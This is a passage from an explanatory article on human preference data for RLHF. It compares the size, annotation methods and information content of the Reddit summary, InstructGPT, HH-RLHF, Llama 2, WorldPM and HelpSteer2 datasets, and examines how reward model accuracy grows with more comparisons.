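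HH-RLHF's comparisons also overlap much less than InstructGPT's ranked pairs. Thirty-six HH-RLHF comparisons involve 72 responses from about nine conversations. Comparisons from the same conversation aren't fully independent, because they share its earlier messages and usually reflect the same worker's taste, but each one is a separate decision about two new responses.

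## How did Meta collect 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2?

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches during 2023, more than eight times as many as Anthropic released in HH-RLHF. Both datasets count comparisons in nearly the same way, so Meta's total is larger because its annotators made more judgments, not because each judgment produced more pairs.

In a July 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*, Thomas Scialom, who led the work on Llama 2, recalled having an annotation budget in the millions of dollars but no idea whether the project needed 100,000, 1 million or 10 million annotations. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude had not published such details. Scialom first planned to collect about 100,000 demonstrations and a smaller set of comparisons, but Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and moved its effort to comparisons. Scialom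 said the team collected no annotations for code, reasoning or languages other than English.

### From a prompt to a graded choice

An annotator wrote a prompt, and two different versions of the chat model responded to it. Meta also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Using different versions and temperatures made the two responses less alike. After training a new version, Meta used it and the previous one to write responses for the next batch, so Meta could also tell from the annotators' choices whether the new version was better.

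Annotators chose one response, following Meta's criteria, with no option to call a tie. They then graded the preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta kept its least certain comparisons, whose share grew as the models improved. Anthropic dropped its comparisons with the weakest rating, and OpenAI dropped tied pairs from InstructGPT's rankings, so Meta's total includes many judgments that the other two would have left out.

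Meta also used the grades in training. It subtracted a margin m from the difference between the two scores:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m )

The margin is larger when the annotator saw a bigger difference. Meta tried one set of margins that rose from 0 for "negligibly better" to 1 for "significantly better", and another that rose from 0 to 3. If the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, the loss is about 0.31 without a margin. With a margin of 1, it is −log σ(0), or about 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Either set of margins raised the helpfulness reward model's average accuracy by only about half a percentage point, from 62.5% to roughly 63%.

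Meta had annotators compare two responses instead of ranking a longer list, mainly to get more varied prompts. In the time it takes to read nine responses to one prompt, an annotator can read two responses to each of four prompts. The variety was also useful later, because Meta reused prompts from the annotation in reinforcement learning. Meta did not report a test of pairs against rankings, and it left other formats for future work.

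Applicants for the annotation work had to pass four tests:

- A 50-minute test covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style.
- A second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two answers to write. Applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.
- A third had 31 questions on grading and ranking responses. Applicants had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26 of them, or at least 87%.
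- In the last, applicants wrote responses to at least six prompts, and Meta's team graded each one.

The third test was stricter than OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, which had a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, though Meta's questions may have been easier. Meta also had content managers review annotations before using them for training. They checked for things like grammar and consistency with the earlier conversation. These criteria suit written responses better than choices between responses, so it is unclear whether anyone reviewed the comparisons.

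### Separate tasks for helpfulness and safety

Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety because a response can do well on one and badly on the other. Detailed instructions for making a bomb might be helpful to the person who asked, but they are unsafe.

In the safety task, annotators wrote prompts that they thought would provoke an unsafe response. Meta's instructions covered both the topic of the request and the way of asking. The three groups of topics were criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and advice that requires a qualified professional, such as medical advice. The ways of asking included false premises, misspellings, role-play and languages other than English.

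Annotators then chose the safer response, whereas Anthropic's workers had chosen the more harmful one. Meta also labeled whether each response was safe:

| Preferred response | Other response | Share of safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% |

Fewer than one in five comparisons therefore paired a safe response with an unsafe one. Meta excluded comparisons in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people should prefer the safer response, so the table has no row for them. Meta does not report how many it excluded.

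Meta also doesn't report how many comparisons were for helpfulness and how many were for safety. The only evidence is an experiment that used a fixed set of about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and varied the number of safety samples up to about 0.1 million. If each sample is one comparison, safety made up about a tenth of the data, which would be roughly 140,000 of the final total. The experiment's one million samples are close to the 957,854 comparisons in the first 12 batches, so Meta may have run it before the last two batches arrived.

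### Fourteen batches of growing size

An appendix to *Llama 2* lists every batch. The running totals here are sums of its counts:

| Batch | Comparisons | Running total | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per example | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
| 2 | 17,072 | 22,633 | 4.0 | 555 | 171 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 | 3.9 | 603 | 196 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 3.9 | 653 | 183 |
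| 5 | 49,375 | 138,360 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 | 4.1 | 655 | 198 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 3.9 | 662 | 210 |
| 8 | 95,235 | 375,729 | 3.6 | 670 | 212 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 | 3.6 | 675 | 215 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 11 | 136,868 | 776,561 | 3.8 | 812 | 251 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 3.9 | 817 | 251 |
| 13 | 210,881 | 1,168,735 | 4.2 | 906 | 256 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

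The last three batches hold 45% of the data, as much as the first ten combined. The last batch is about one and a half times the size of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, counting that dataset's test data. Meta updated its models as the batches came in so that the reward models would keep up with the chat model, so most of the comparisons presumably involve later versions of the chat model.

Meta attributes the growth to bringing in more annotators over time and to annotators working more efficiently as they became familiar with the task. It does not say how much each contributed, but most of the growth must have come from additional annotators. For practice alone to explain a 45-fold increase, an annotator who needed ten minutes per comparison in the first week would have had to finish one in about 13 seconds by the last. The responses were also getting longer, which should have slowed people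 down.

Meta does not say how many annotators it used, but the last batch allows a rough estimate. If each comparison took two minutes, about the least time that OpenAI's Reddit summaries could have taken, the batch's 249,356 comparisons would have required about 8,300 hours, or a 40-hour week from about 200 people. At five minutes each, they would have required about 520 people. The first batch would have needed only about 5 to 12 people at the same speeds.

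### Longer responses and harder prompts

An example in Meta's table is the conversation so far plus one of the two responses. The average example grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last. Meta attributes this to an effort to collect more multi-turn conversations, but the table only partly supports that explanation. The average number of turns was 4.4 in the first batch and 4.3 in the last, after falling to 3.6 in the eighth and ninth. Over the same 14 weeks, the average response grew by 63%, so longer responses account for most of the increase. Extra turns did contribute between the ninth batch and the last, when turns and response length each rose by about a fifth.

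Meta reports an average of 3.9 turns per conversation across all batches. If annotators made a choice at every turn, as Anthropic's did, the 1.4 million comparisons came from roughly 360,000 conversations. The true number could be lower, because Meta may have averaged over comparisons instead of whole conversations, counting a choice made at the second turn as a two-turn dialogue. That could explain why Meta lists 3.0 turns for Anthropic's conversations, when Anthropic reports about four comparisons in each. If so, Meta's own conversations averaged more than 3.9 turns.

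Meta also asked annotators for relatively simple prompts while the first model was in use, then for more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. To check whether the prompts had become harder, it had models respond to the helpfulness prompts from each batch and scored the responses with a reward model. The scores fell from batch to batch, which suggests that the newer prompts were harder. The prompts did not get much longer, averaging 25 tokens in the first batch and 32 in the last.

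### Meta's own data and the public datasets

The main table of preference data in the paper has a total of 2,919,326 comparisons, about twice the number Meta collected. The rest comes from seven public datasets:

| Dataset | Comparisons in Meta's table | Where the preferences come from |
|---|---|---|
| Meta (helpfulness and safety) | 1,418,091 | Meta's annotators |
| StackExchange | 1,038,480 | Users' votes on answers |
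| OpenAI Summarize | 176,625 | OpenAI's annotators |
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
| Stanford SHP | 74,882 | Votes on Reddit |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | Anthropic's crowdworkers |
| Synthetic GPT-J | 33,139 | Synthetic data |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 13,333 | OpenAI's annotators |

(The rows add up to 2,920,903, which is 1,577 more than the printed total. Meta does not explain the difference, but it is too small to matter.)

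More than two thirds of the public data comes from StackExchange, where nobody was paid to compare answers side by side. The public datasets of paid comparisons, from OpenAI and Anthropic, total 356,311 by Meta's count, and Meta collected about four times as many. Meta had 2.9 million comparisons available for training, of which it collected 1.4 million.

Meta first trained reward models on the public datasets while it was still collecting its own comparisons. It kept the public datasets because they did no measurable harm, and because it thought more varied data might make it harder for the chat model to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

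It then trained two reward models, each on a different mixture:

- The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus a sample of its safety comparisons and the public data. The description of the proportions is ambiguous, but most likely the added data matched the helpfulness comparisons in number.
- The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, which together made up 90% of its mixture. The other 10% was helpfulness data from Meta and the public datasets. Meta found that this 10% especially improved accuracy when both responses were safe.

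If a tenth of Meta's comparisons concerned safety, the safety model's mixture had a little over 200,000 comparisons and the helpfulness model's had about 2.5 million. Meta set aside 1,000 examples from each batch for testing. So neither reward model trained on all 2.9 million comparisons, and the safety model used only a small part of Meta's own 1.4 million.

### What Meta did not publish

Meta was unusually open for the time. *Alignment-as-a-service*, an Interconnects article about the companies that sell this kind of data, describes the Llama 2 paper as the most public example of what AI developers pay for. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), a proposal for standard disclosures by AI developers, uses the same paper as its example of disclosure about human labor.

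Yet the paper has little information about the annotators. Meta does not name the several annotation platforms and vendors it used, though it found that models trained on their demonstrations differed markedly in quality. It reports that over 350 people took part in red-teaming, but this was a separate exercise that included employees and outside experts, so the figure is not a count of annotators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores AI developers on whether they disclose the wages of people who work on training data and the countries where those workers live. Meta discloses neither for its annotators.

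The cost is also unknown. In a July 2023 blog post, also titled *Llama 2*, Lambert estimated it at more than $8 million in one place and about $25 million in another, assuming market rates. He had corrected an earlier estimate that was off by a factor of two because he calculated it per prompt instead of per comparison.

Meta also doesn't say how many people judged each pair in the training data. For most pairs it was probably one, because Meta describes collecting three votes only for its evaluations of finished models. Lambert's post refers to a consensus of three votes per pair, which would mean over four million judgments behind the 1.4 million comparisons. Meta must have collected repeated judgments for some pairs, because it notes that annotators agreed more often when the responses were clearly different. But it gives no agreement rate for the training data to compare with the 63%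 for HH-RLHF or the 73% for the Reddit summaries.

Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 chat models but not the comparisons or the reward models, so outside researchers have to rely on Meta's own tables for information about the comparisons. With HH-RLHF, they can count the rows and examine the conversations themselves, as Chehbouni and colleagues did.

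## How large is the growth when every dataset is counted in the same unit?

Meta's Llama 2 dataset has 22 times as many comparisons as OpenAI's Reddit summary dataset and about nine times as many as Anthropic's HH-RLHF. It has between 1.2 and 43 times as many as InstructGPT's dataset, depending on how one reasonably converts rankings into comparisons, since InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once.

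In this table, "est." marks figures that depend on an assumption or an average:

| Dataset | Prompts or dialogues | Human judgments | Training pairs | Text, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries (2020) | Unknown, at most 123,169 posts | 64,832 comparisons | 64,832 | 26 million (est.) |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,207 prompts | 33,207 rankings (est.) | 199,242 to 1,195,452 (est.) | 18 to 33 million (est.) |
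| HH-RLHF (2022) | 40,000 dialogues (est.) | 162,000 comparisons | 162,000 | 29 million (est.) |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 360,000 dialogues (est.) | 1,418,091 comparisons (est.) | 1,418,091 | 708 million (est.) |

The estimates of human judgments assume one annotator per prompt for InstructGPT and one per pair for Llama 2. Both developers must have collected some repeated judgments, since they discuss how often annotators agreed. The count of InstructGPT's training pairs is a range because OpenAI doesn't report how many responses each ranking included, and ties would lower the whole range.

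The growth estimate depends on the source, even for the Reddit summaries. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives 92,000 comparisons, which makes Llama 2's dataset 15 times larger instead of 22. Meta's table covers both datasets and lists 176,625 Reddit comparisons, so by its figures Llama 2's dataset is only eight times larger.

### Converting rankings into comparisons

When every ranked pair is counted, Llama 2's preference dataset is 1.2 to 7.1 times as large as OpenAI's. The range is wide because each of OpenAI's 33,207 prompts came with four to nine responses. The figure of 43 comes from dividing Meta's 1,418,091 comparisons by OpenAI's number of prompts, which are different units because each prompt produced several comparisons.

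But counting every pair in a ranking overstates how much the annotators contributed, since the eight comparisons between neighbors in a ranking of nine determine all 36 pairs. Counting only neighbors gives InstructGPT about 100,000 to 266,000 comparisons, which makes Llama 2's dataset 5 to 14 times as large.

This count is somewhat too low, because nobody knows which responses are neighbors until the annotator has ranked them. The Plackett-Luce model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to rankings, shows what the neighbor count leaves out. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For three responses ranked A, B, C, the probability is

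P(A, B, C) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C))

where r is each response's score. A ranking of nine responses takes eight such choices, but only the last is between two responses. The first is between nine, and a choice between nine equally likely options carries log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits of information, while a comparison carries at most 1 bit. Over the whole ranking, the choices add up to

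log₂ 9 + log₂ 8 + … + log₂ 2 = log₂ (9!) ≈ 18.5 bits

So the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine carry at most 18.5 bits, about half the maximum for 36 independent comparisons. Pairs from shorter rankings overlap less, so the six pairs from a ranking of four carry up to 4.6 bits, about three quarters of the maximum for six.

These maximums assume that every order is equally likely and that annotators never make mistakes. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, allow for error. They assume that people rank items according to the Plackett-Luce model, and they calculate how accurately anyone could estimate the items' scores from those rankings. According to one of their bounds, the value of a ranking of k items is proportional to

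k − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k)

For a comparison, k is 2 and the result is 0.5. A ranking of four gives 1.92, equivalent to 3.8 comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 6.17, equivalent to 12.3. The conversion is rough for InstructGPT because the bound applies best when the items are about equally good, and it concerns many people ranking overlapping selections from one set of items, such as movies. Most of InstructGPT's responses appear in only one ranking.

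The table shows how much each way of counting changes the result:

| What to count in each ranking | Ranking of four | Ranking of nine | InstructGPT total | Size of Llama 2 relative to InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 1 | 1 | 33,207 | 43 times |
| Pairs with no response in common | 2 | 4 | 66,000 to 133,000 | 11 to 21 times |
| Neighboring responses | 3 | 8 | 100,000 to 266,000 | 5 to 14 times |
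| Equivalent comparisons, from the bound of Hajek and colleagues | 3.8 | 12.3 | 127,000 to 410,000 | 3.5 to 11 times |
| Maximum information in bits | 4.6 | 18.5 | 152,000 to 613,000 | 2.3 to 9.3 times |
| All ranked pairs | 6 | 36 | 199,000 to 1,195,000 | 1.2 to 7.1 times |

The ends of these ranges are unlikely, since they require every ranking to have had four responses or every ranking nine. If all ranking lengths from four to nine were equally common, Llama 2's dataset would be about eight times as large by neighboring responses, five times by equivalent comparisons, four times by bits and twice as large by ranked pairs. Five times is probably the most reasonable single figure, because equivalent comparisons account for both the overlap between pairs and annotators' mistakes.

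### What training on ranked pairs loses

OpenAI trained its reward model on the pairs, although it could have used each ranking as a whole. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyzed both methods in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the correct scores as the data grows, but splitting rankings into pairs produces more random error, so it takes more rankings to reach the same accuracy. Their upper bound on this error shrinks as the sample size grows, where the sample size is the number of rankings rather than the total number of pairs.

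Splitting rankings into pairs can cause more error when the rankings are incomplete. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) shows that treating the resulting pairs as independent can produce estimates that stay wrong however much data one collects. Its solution is to weight some pairs more than others. Some of InstructGPT's rankings were incomplete in a sense, because OpenAI dropped tied pairs. It is unknown whether this caused any noticeable error.

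### Comparisons from the same dialogue

HH-RLHF and Llama 2 have a milder form of the same problem, because comparisons from the same dialogue share a topic, earlier messages and usually an annotator. If that annotator likes long answers, all four or so choices in a typical dialogue may reflect that preference.

Survey statisticians correct for this kind of grouping with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

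where n is the number of comparisons, m is the number per dialogue, and ρ measures how similar the comparisons within a dialogue are. If ρ is 0, every comparison counts in full. If ρ is 1, each dialogue counts only once. With a ρ of 0.2, chosen only as an illustration, HH-RLHF's 162,000 comparisons would be worth about 101,000 independent ones. Llama 2's 1.4 million would be worth about 900,000, assuming its annotators made a choice at each of an average of 3.9 turns.

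Llama 2's dataset is about nine times larger than HH-RLHF whatever the value of ρ, because the dialogues in both are about equally long. The correction would narrow the gap between Llama 2 and InstructGPT, but it should then apply to InstructGPT too, because OpenAI's customers contributed about five prompts each and some were presumably variations on one task. If each dialogue and each prompt counts once, Llama 2's dataset is 11 times larger than InstructGPT's.

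How the developers handled close calls affects the comparison with HH-RLHF more. Meta kept its near-ties, while Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences. Near-ties contain little information about quality. Meta's helpfulness reward model correctly predicted only 55% of those in its helpfulness test set, where guessing would give 50%. Meta doesn't give their overall share as a number, but if they made up half of the dataset, removing them would leave about 709,000 comparisons, or 4.4 times HH-RLHF.

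Discounting comparisons between two very similar responses would be a poor way to correct the counts. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that HH-RLHF has many more such pairs than UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated responses and judgments. But training reward models only on pairs with dissimilar responses often helped their smallest model, with 350 million parameters, and made little difference to models with a billion or more.

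### Counting text instead of judgments

Llama 2's lead over HH-RLHF is much greater in text than in comparisons. *Llama 2* reports the average length of an example, which is the conversation so far plus one response, for both datasets:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Tokens per example | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 122,387 | 251.5 | 31 million |
| Anthropic Harmless | 43,966 | 152.5 | 7 million |
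| Meta | 1,418,091 | 798.5 | 1,132 million |

By these figures, Meta has 8.5 times Anthropic's comparisons but 30 times its text, 1.13 billion tokens against 37 million.

These totals count some text repeatedly. In a dialogue with four comparisons, the opening message and the response chosen at the first turn are part of the second, third and fourth examples as well. The totals also leave out one of the two responses in every comparison. Both problems disappear if one counts only the latest prompt and both responses:

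- Llama 2 has 31.4 + 2 × 234.1 = 499.6 tokens per comparison, or 708 million in total.
- HH-RLHF has 194.5 tokens per helpfulness comparison and 108.5 per harmlessness comparison, or 29 million in total.

Llama 2's dataset is then 25 times larger than HH-RLHF, so repeated text explains only a small part of the gap. Beyond the number of comparisons, most of the difference comes from longer responses, which average 234 tokens in Llama 2 and 77 in HH-RLHF.

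The same method gives about 26 million tokens for the Reddit summaries, where the average prompt has 336 tokens and the average summary has 35. This estimate is less certain because Meta's averages appear to include OpenAI's validation data, which contains some news articles, according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. HH-RLHF has 2.5 times as many comparisons as the Reddit dataset but only slightly more text, because Reddit posts are much longer than most chat messages.

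For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report an average prompt length of 199 tokens but not the length of the responses that annotators ranked. The demonstrations that annotators wrote for customers' prompts averaged 88 tokens. If the ranked responses were about as long, the dataset has 18 million tokens with four responses per prompt and 33 million with nine. OpenAI and Meta divide text into tokens differently, so small differences between their totals mean little.

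Measured by amount of text, the datasets hardly grew between 2020 and 2022, but Meta's later dataset was more than 20 times larger than any of the other three. The amount of text is a reasonable guide to how much annotators had to read, but a poor one to how much information they gave the developer, since a choice between two long essays still provides at most one bit.

### Which claims about growth hold in every unit?

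Llama 2's dataset is the largest of the four by every measure in the first table. This holds even in the case most favorable to InstructGPT, with nine responses in every ranking, no ties and every ranked pair counted in full.

Llama 2's preference dataset is also at least eight times as large as HH-RLHF in comparisons, dialogues and text, as long as near-ties count. It has 22 times as many comparisons as the Reddit dataset and 27 times as much text. It also has about 2.9 times as many prompts, counting each dialogue once, if OpenAI used every post in its filtered collection. The ratio is higher if OpenAI used fewer.

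Llama 2's preference dataset is 43 times larger than InstructGPT's only when measured in prompts, and only if every message in a Llama 2 dialogue counts as a separate prompt. Which of the two 2022 datasets is larger also depends on the unit. HH-RLHF has more dialogues than InstructGPT has prompts, but InstructGPT has more training pairs, and either could be larger when counted by neighboring responses. There is also no clear evidence of steady growth before 2023. HH-RLHF has 2.5 times as many comparisons as the Reddit dataset, but WebGPT, which came between them, has only a third as many as the Reddit dataset.

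## Did more comparisons make better reward models?

More comparisons made reward models more accurate, but the gains were small. In tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, each doubling of the dataset raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Accuracy here means how often a reward model scores the annotator's preferred response higher, on comparisons not used in training.

### What each doubling added

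Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 of their Reddit comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, tripling the data raises accuracy about as much as doubling the model's size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was nearly as accurate as a single human annotator.

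Bai and colleagues also wanted to know whether to invest in more data or in larger models, and their results favored data. For helpfulness comparisons, accuracy roughly followed the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the data adds 1.0 point and doubling the model's size adds only 0.5. The formula did not carry over to other data. When the team trained the same range of models on OpenAI's summary comparisons, the results changed abruptly somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters, perhaps because a model with about 6 billion parameters had written the summaries.

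Meta trained reward models of several sizes on the growing Llama 2 dataset as each weekly batch arrived. Larger models did better with the same data, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended, so Meta concluded that more annotation would have helped. It published this trend only as a graph, without stating how much accuracy improved with each doubling of the data.

Stiennon and colleagues' rate gives a rough estimate of how much Meta's extra data could have helped. Going from 64,832 comparisons to 1,418,091 multiplies the data by 21.9, which is log₂ 21.9 ≈ 4.5 doublings. At 1.1 points per doubling, that comes to about 5 points. The last doubling alone requires about 709,000 comparisons, half of Meta's dataset, and would add about one point.

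This calculation is only illustrative. The rate comes from short summaries and from datasets no larger than 64,000 comparisons, while Meta's annotators judged chat responses. The gains also have to shrink eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and disagreement between annotators keeps the maximum below that.

The published accuracies don't show a 5-point gain either. Bai and colleagues' formula gives about 72% for a very large model trained on 80,000 comparisons. Meta had far more data, but its helpfulness reward model reached only 63% on Meta's own helpfulness test. It scored 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, some of which may have been in its training mixture. Meta's comparisons therefore seem to have been harder to predict, and the lower figure doesn't mean its reward model was worse.

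### Near-ties and disagreement

Meta's comparisons were hard to predict partly because many of them were close. Accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the annotator had preferred one response:

| Annotator's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
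| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

As the chat model improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good responses. The share of near-ties rose sharply from batch to batch, and the share of pairs in which one response was rated "significantly better" fell.

Meta shows these shares only in a chart, but the accuracies limit how large the share of "significantly better" pairs can be. The helpfulness model's accuracy is 26 points higher on those pairs than on near-ties, while its overall accuracy is 8.5 points higher than on near-ties. The "significantly better" pairs can therefore make up at most 8.5 / 26, or about a third, of the helpfulness test. Their share of the training data was probably lower, because Meta took 1,000 test examples from every batch, while the later batches supplied most of the training data.

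A growing share of near-ties can hide an improvement in the reward model. If a tenth of the helpfulness pairs moved from the grade for the clearest preferences to the grade for near-ties, overall accuracy would fall by 2.6 points. That is more than the gain from doubling the data twice at Stiennon and colleagues' rate.

Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they tested their preference models only on pairs in which both responses had high scores. They suggested three reasons: telling two sophisticated responses apart may require a more capable model, the dataset had few excellent responses to learn from, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. More data could help with the shortage of excellent responses, but it wouldn't make two high-scoring responses less similar.

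The agreement rate between annotators also limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose that a share q of annotators prefers the more popular response in every pair. A perfect reward model always picks that response and matches a random annotator with probability q. Two random annotators agree if both choose the more popular response or both choose the other, so their agreement rate is

a = q² + (1 − q)²

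and solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on 72% of Reddit comparisons. If all pairs were equally difficult, a reward model could predict an annotator's choices with at most 83% accuracy. The limit is lower if pairs differ in difficulty. It would fall to 72% if annotators were unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided about the rest, so the true limit is somewhere between 72% and 83%.

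Meta doesn't report how often its annotators agreed on near-ties. If they agreed on 55%, the maximum accuracy for those pairs would be between 55% and 66%, so the reward model's 55% accuracy may have left little room for improvement. Near-ties can still be useful for training, since a model can average out mistakes over many examples. In the Reddit project, reward models did better with the low-confidence judgments than without them.

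### Fifteen million votes from a forum

Most researchers can't afford to test much larger datasets of paid comparisons, but forum votes are free. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each pair came from the same question, and the answer with more net votes counted as preferred. The team, mostly from Alibaba, used versions of the company's Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

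They chose StackExchange after training the 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They tested the three resulting models on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Although the number of pairs was the same, the StackExchange model scored 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora.

With the full dataset, the effect of more data depended on the kind of test:

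- On adversarial tests, where the worse response has a planted error or misses the point of the question, models of all three sizes kept improving.
- On objective tests, which have correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, the largest model improved steadily. The middle one improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve on any.
- On subjective tests, which ask which response people or an AI judge preferred, no model improved steadily. Performance soon leveled off or got worse.

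The subjective tests are closest to what Meta and Anthropic collected. The judgments in these tests came from trained annotators, GPT-4 and users of the website Chatbot Arena.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that style was part of the explanation. Early in training, the reward model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. Most of the later improvement came on pairs where voters had preferred the shorter answer. As the model relied less on length, it may have agreed less with judges who like long answers. After a correction for length and formatting, the largest model predicted the human judgments better than the middle one did, though it was still slightly worse at predicting GPT-4's. More training data still didn't help, and the team didn't explain why.

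These results suggest that more judgments from one group of people do not necessarily help a model predict the preferences of another. The training data came from forum voters and the tests from other people, whose tastes may differ. When Meta tested its reward models on judgments by its own annotators, accuracy kept rising, so the results don't rule out that a developer would gain from millions of additional paid comparisons.

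### Ten thousand carefully made pairs

In June 2024, the highest-scoring reward model on RewardBench was trained on a much smaller dataset. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip company NVIDIA built the dataset from 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that were closest to each other and dropped pairs on which the annotators still disagreed widely.

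To compare datasets, the team trained the same model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2 and on three older datasets:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |

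HH-RLHF has about 15 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, but the reward model trained on it scored 15 points lower overall. The gap was largest in reasoning and in Chat-Hard, which uses subtly flawed responses to mislead reward models. The HH-RLHF model did slightly better on ordinary chat, where the differences between responses are easy to see. It also did better on a separate group of older preference tests, scoring 68.8% against 66.5%.

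Better labels can't explain the whole gap, because HelpSteer2 also has newer responses. Most came from several generations of NVIDIA's models, and nearly all were coherent. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared responses from its early models, and many of the red-teaming comparisons were between two poor responses. The format of the labels seems to matter less. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a follow-up from later in 2024, added direct preferences to the ratings. In its tests, a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, and one trained on preferences and their strength scored 92.7%. Combining the two kinds of data gave 93.7%.

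HelpSteer2 also took more work than its size suggests. Each of its 10,681 pairs has three sets of ratings, about 32,000 in total, and NVIDIA discarded about half of everything it collected. Annotators must therefore have rated a pair roughly 64,000 times, about as often as OpenAI's annotators compared two Reddit summaries. Around 1,000 annotators took part, and at least two people reviewed each annotation. NVIDIA put a lot of labor into a small number of pairs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic used theirs to compare as many pairs as possible.

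Better comparisons may make up for having fewer of them, or better base models (the language models that developers turn into reward models) may simply need fewer. HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF were tested with the same base model, so the base model can't explain the 15-point gap. But a better base model did help. When NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, the overall score rose from 88.8% to 92.0%.

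*WorldPM* has a useful test of both explanations. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained the same 72-billion-parameter base model on three datasets of very different sizes. One was HelpSteer2, which has only about 7,000 training pairs after dropping those with equal helpfulness ratings. The others were UltraFeedback, with AI judgments, and a collection from a group called RLHFlow. The accuracies below include a correction for style:

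| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices by Chatbot Arena users | 64.8% | 65.1% | 68.1% |
| Correct answers in mathematics | 69.9% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| Chat-Hard | 84.9% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 69.6% | 60.5% |

The largest dataset has over 100 times as many pairs as the smallest. It gave clearly better results on mathematics and somewhat better ones on Chatbot Arena, where the gain was about half a point per doubling in size. It gave no improvement on Chat-Hard and was 9 points worse on harmlessness. The datasets also differ in content, so these results can't be attributed to size alone. Still, a few thousand careful pairs can match a much larger dataset on some tests, but not all.

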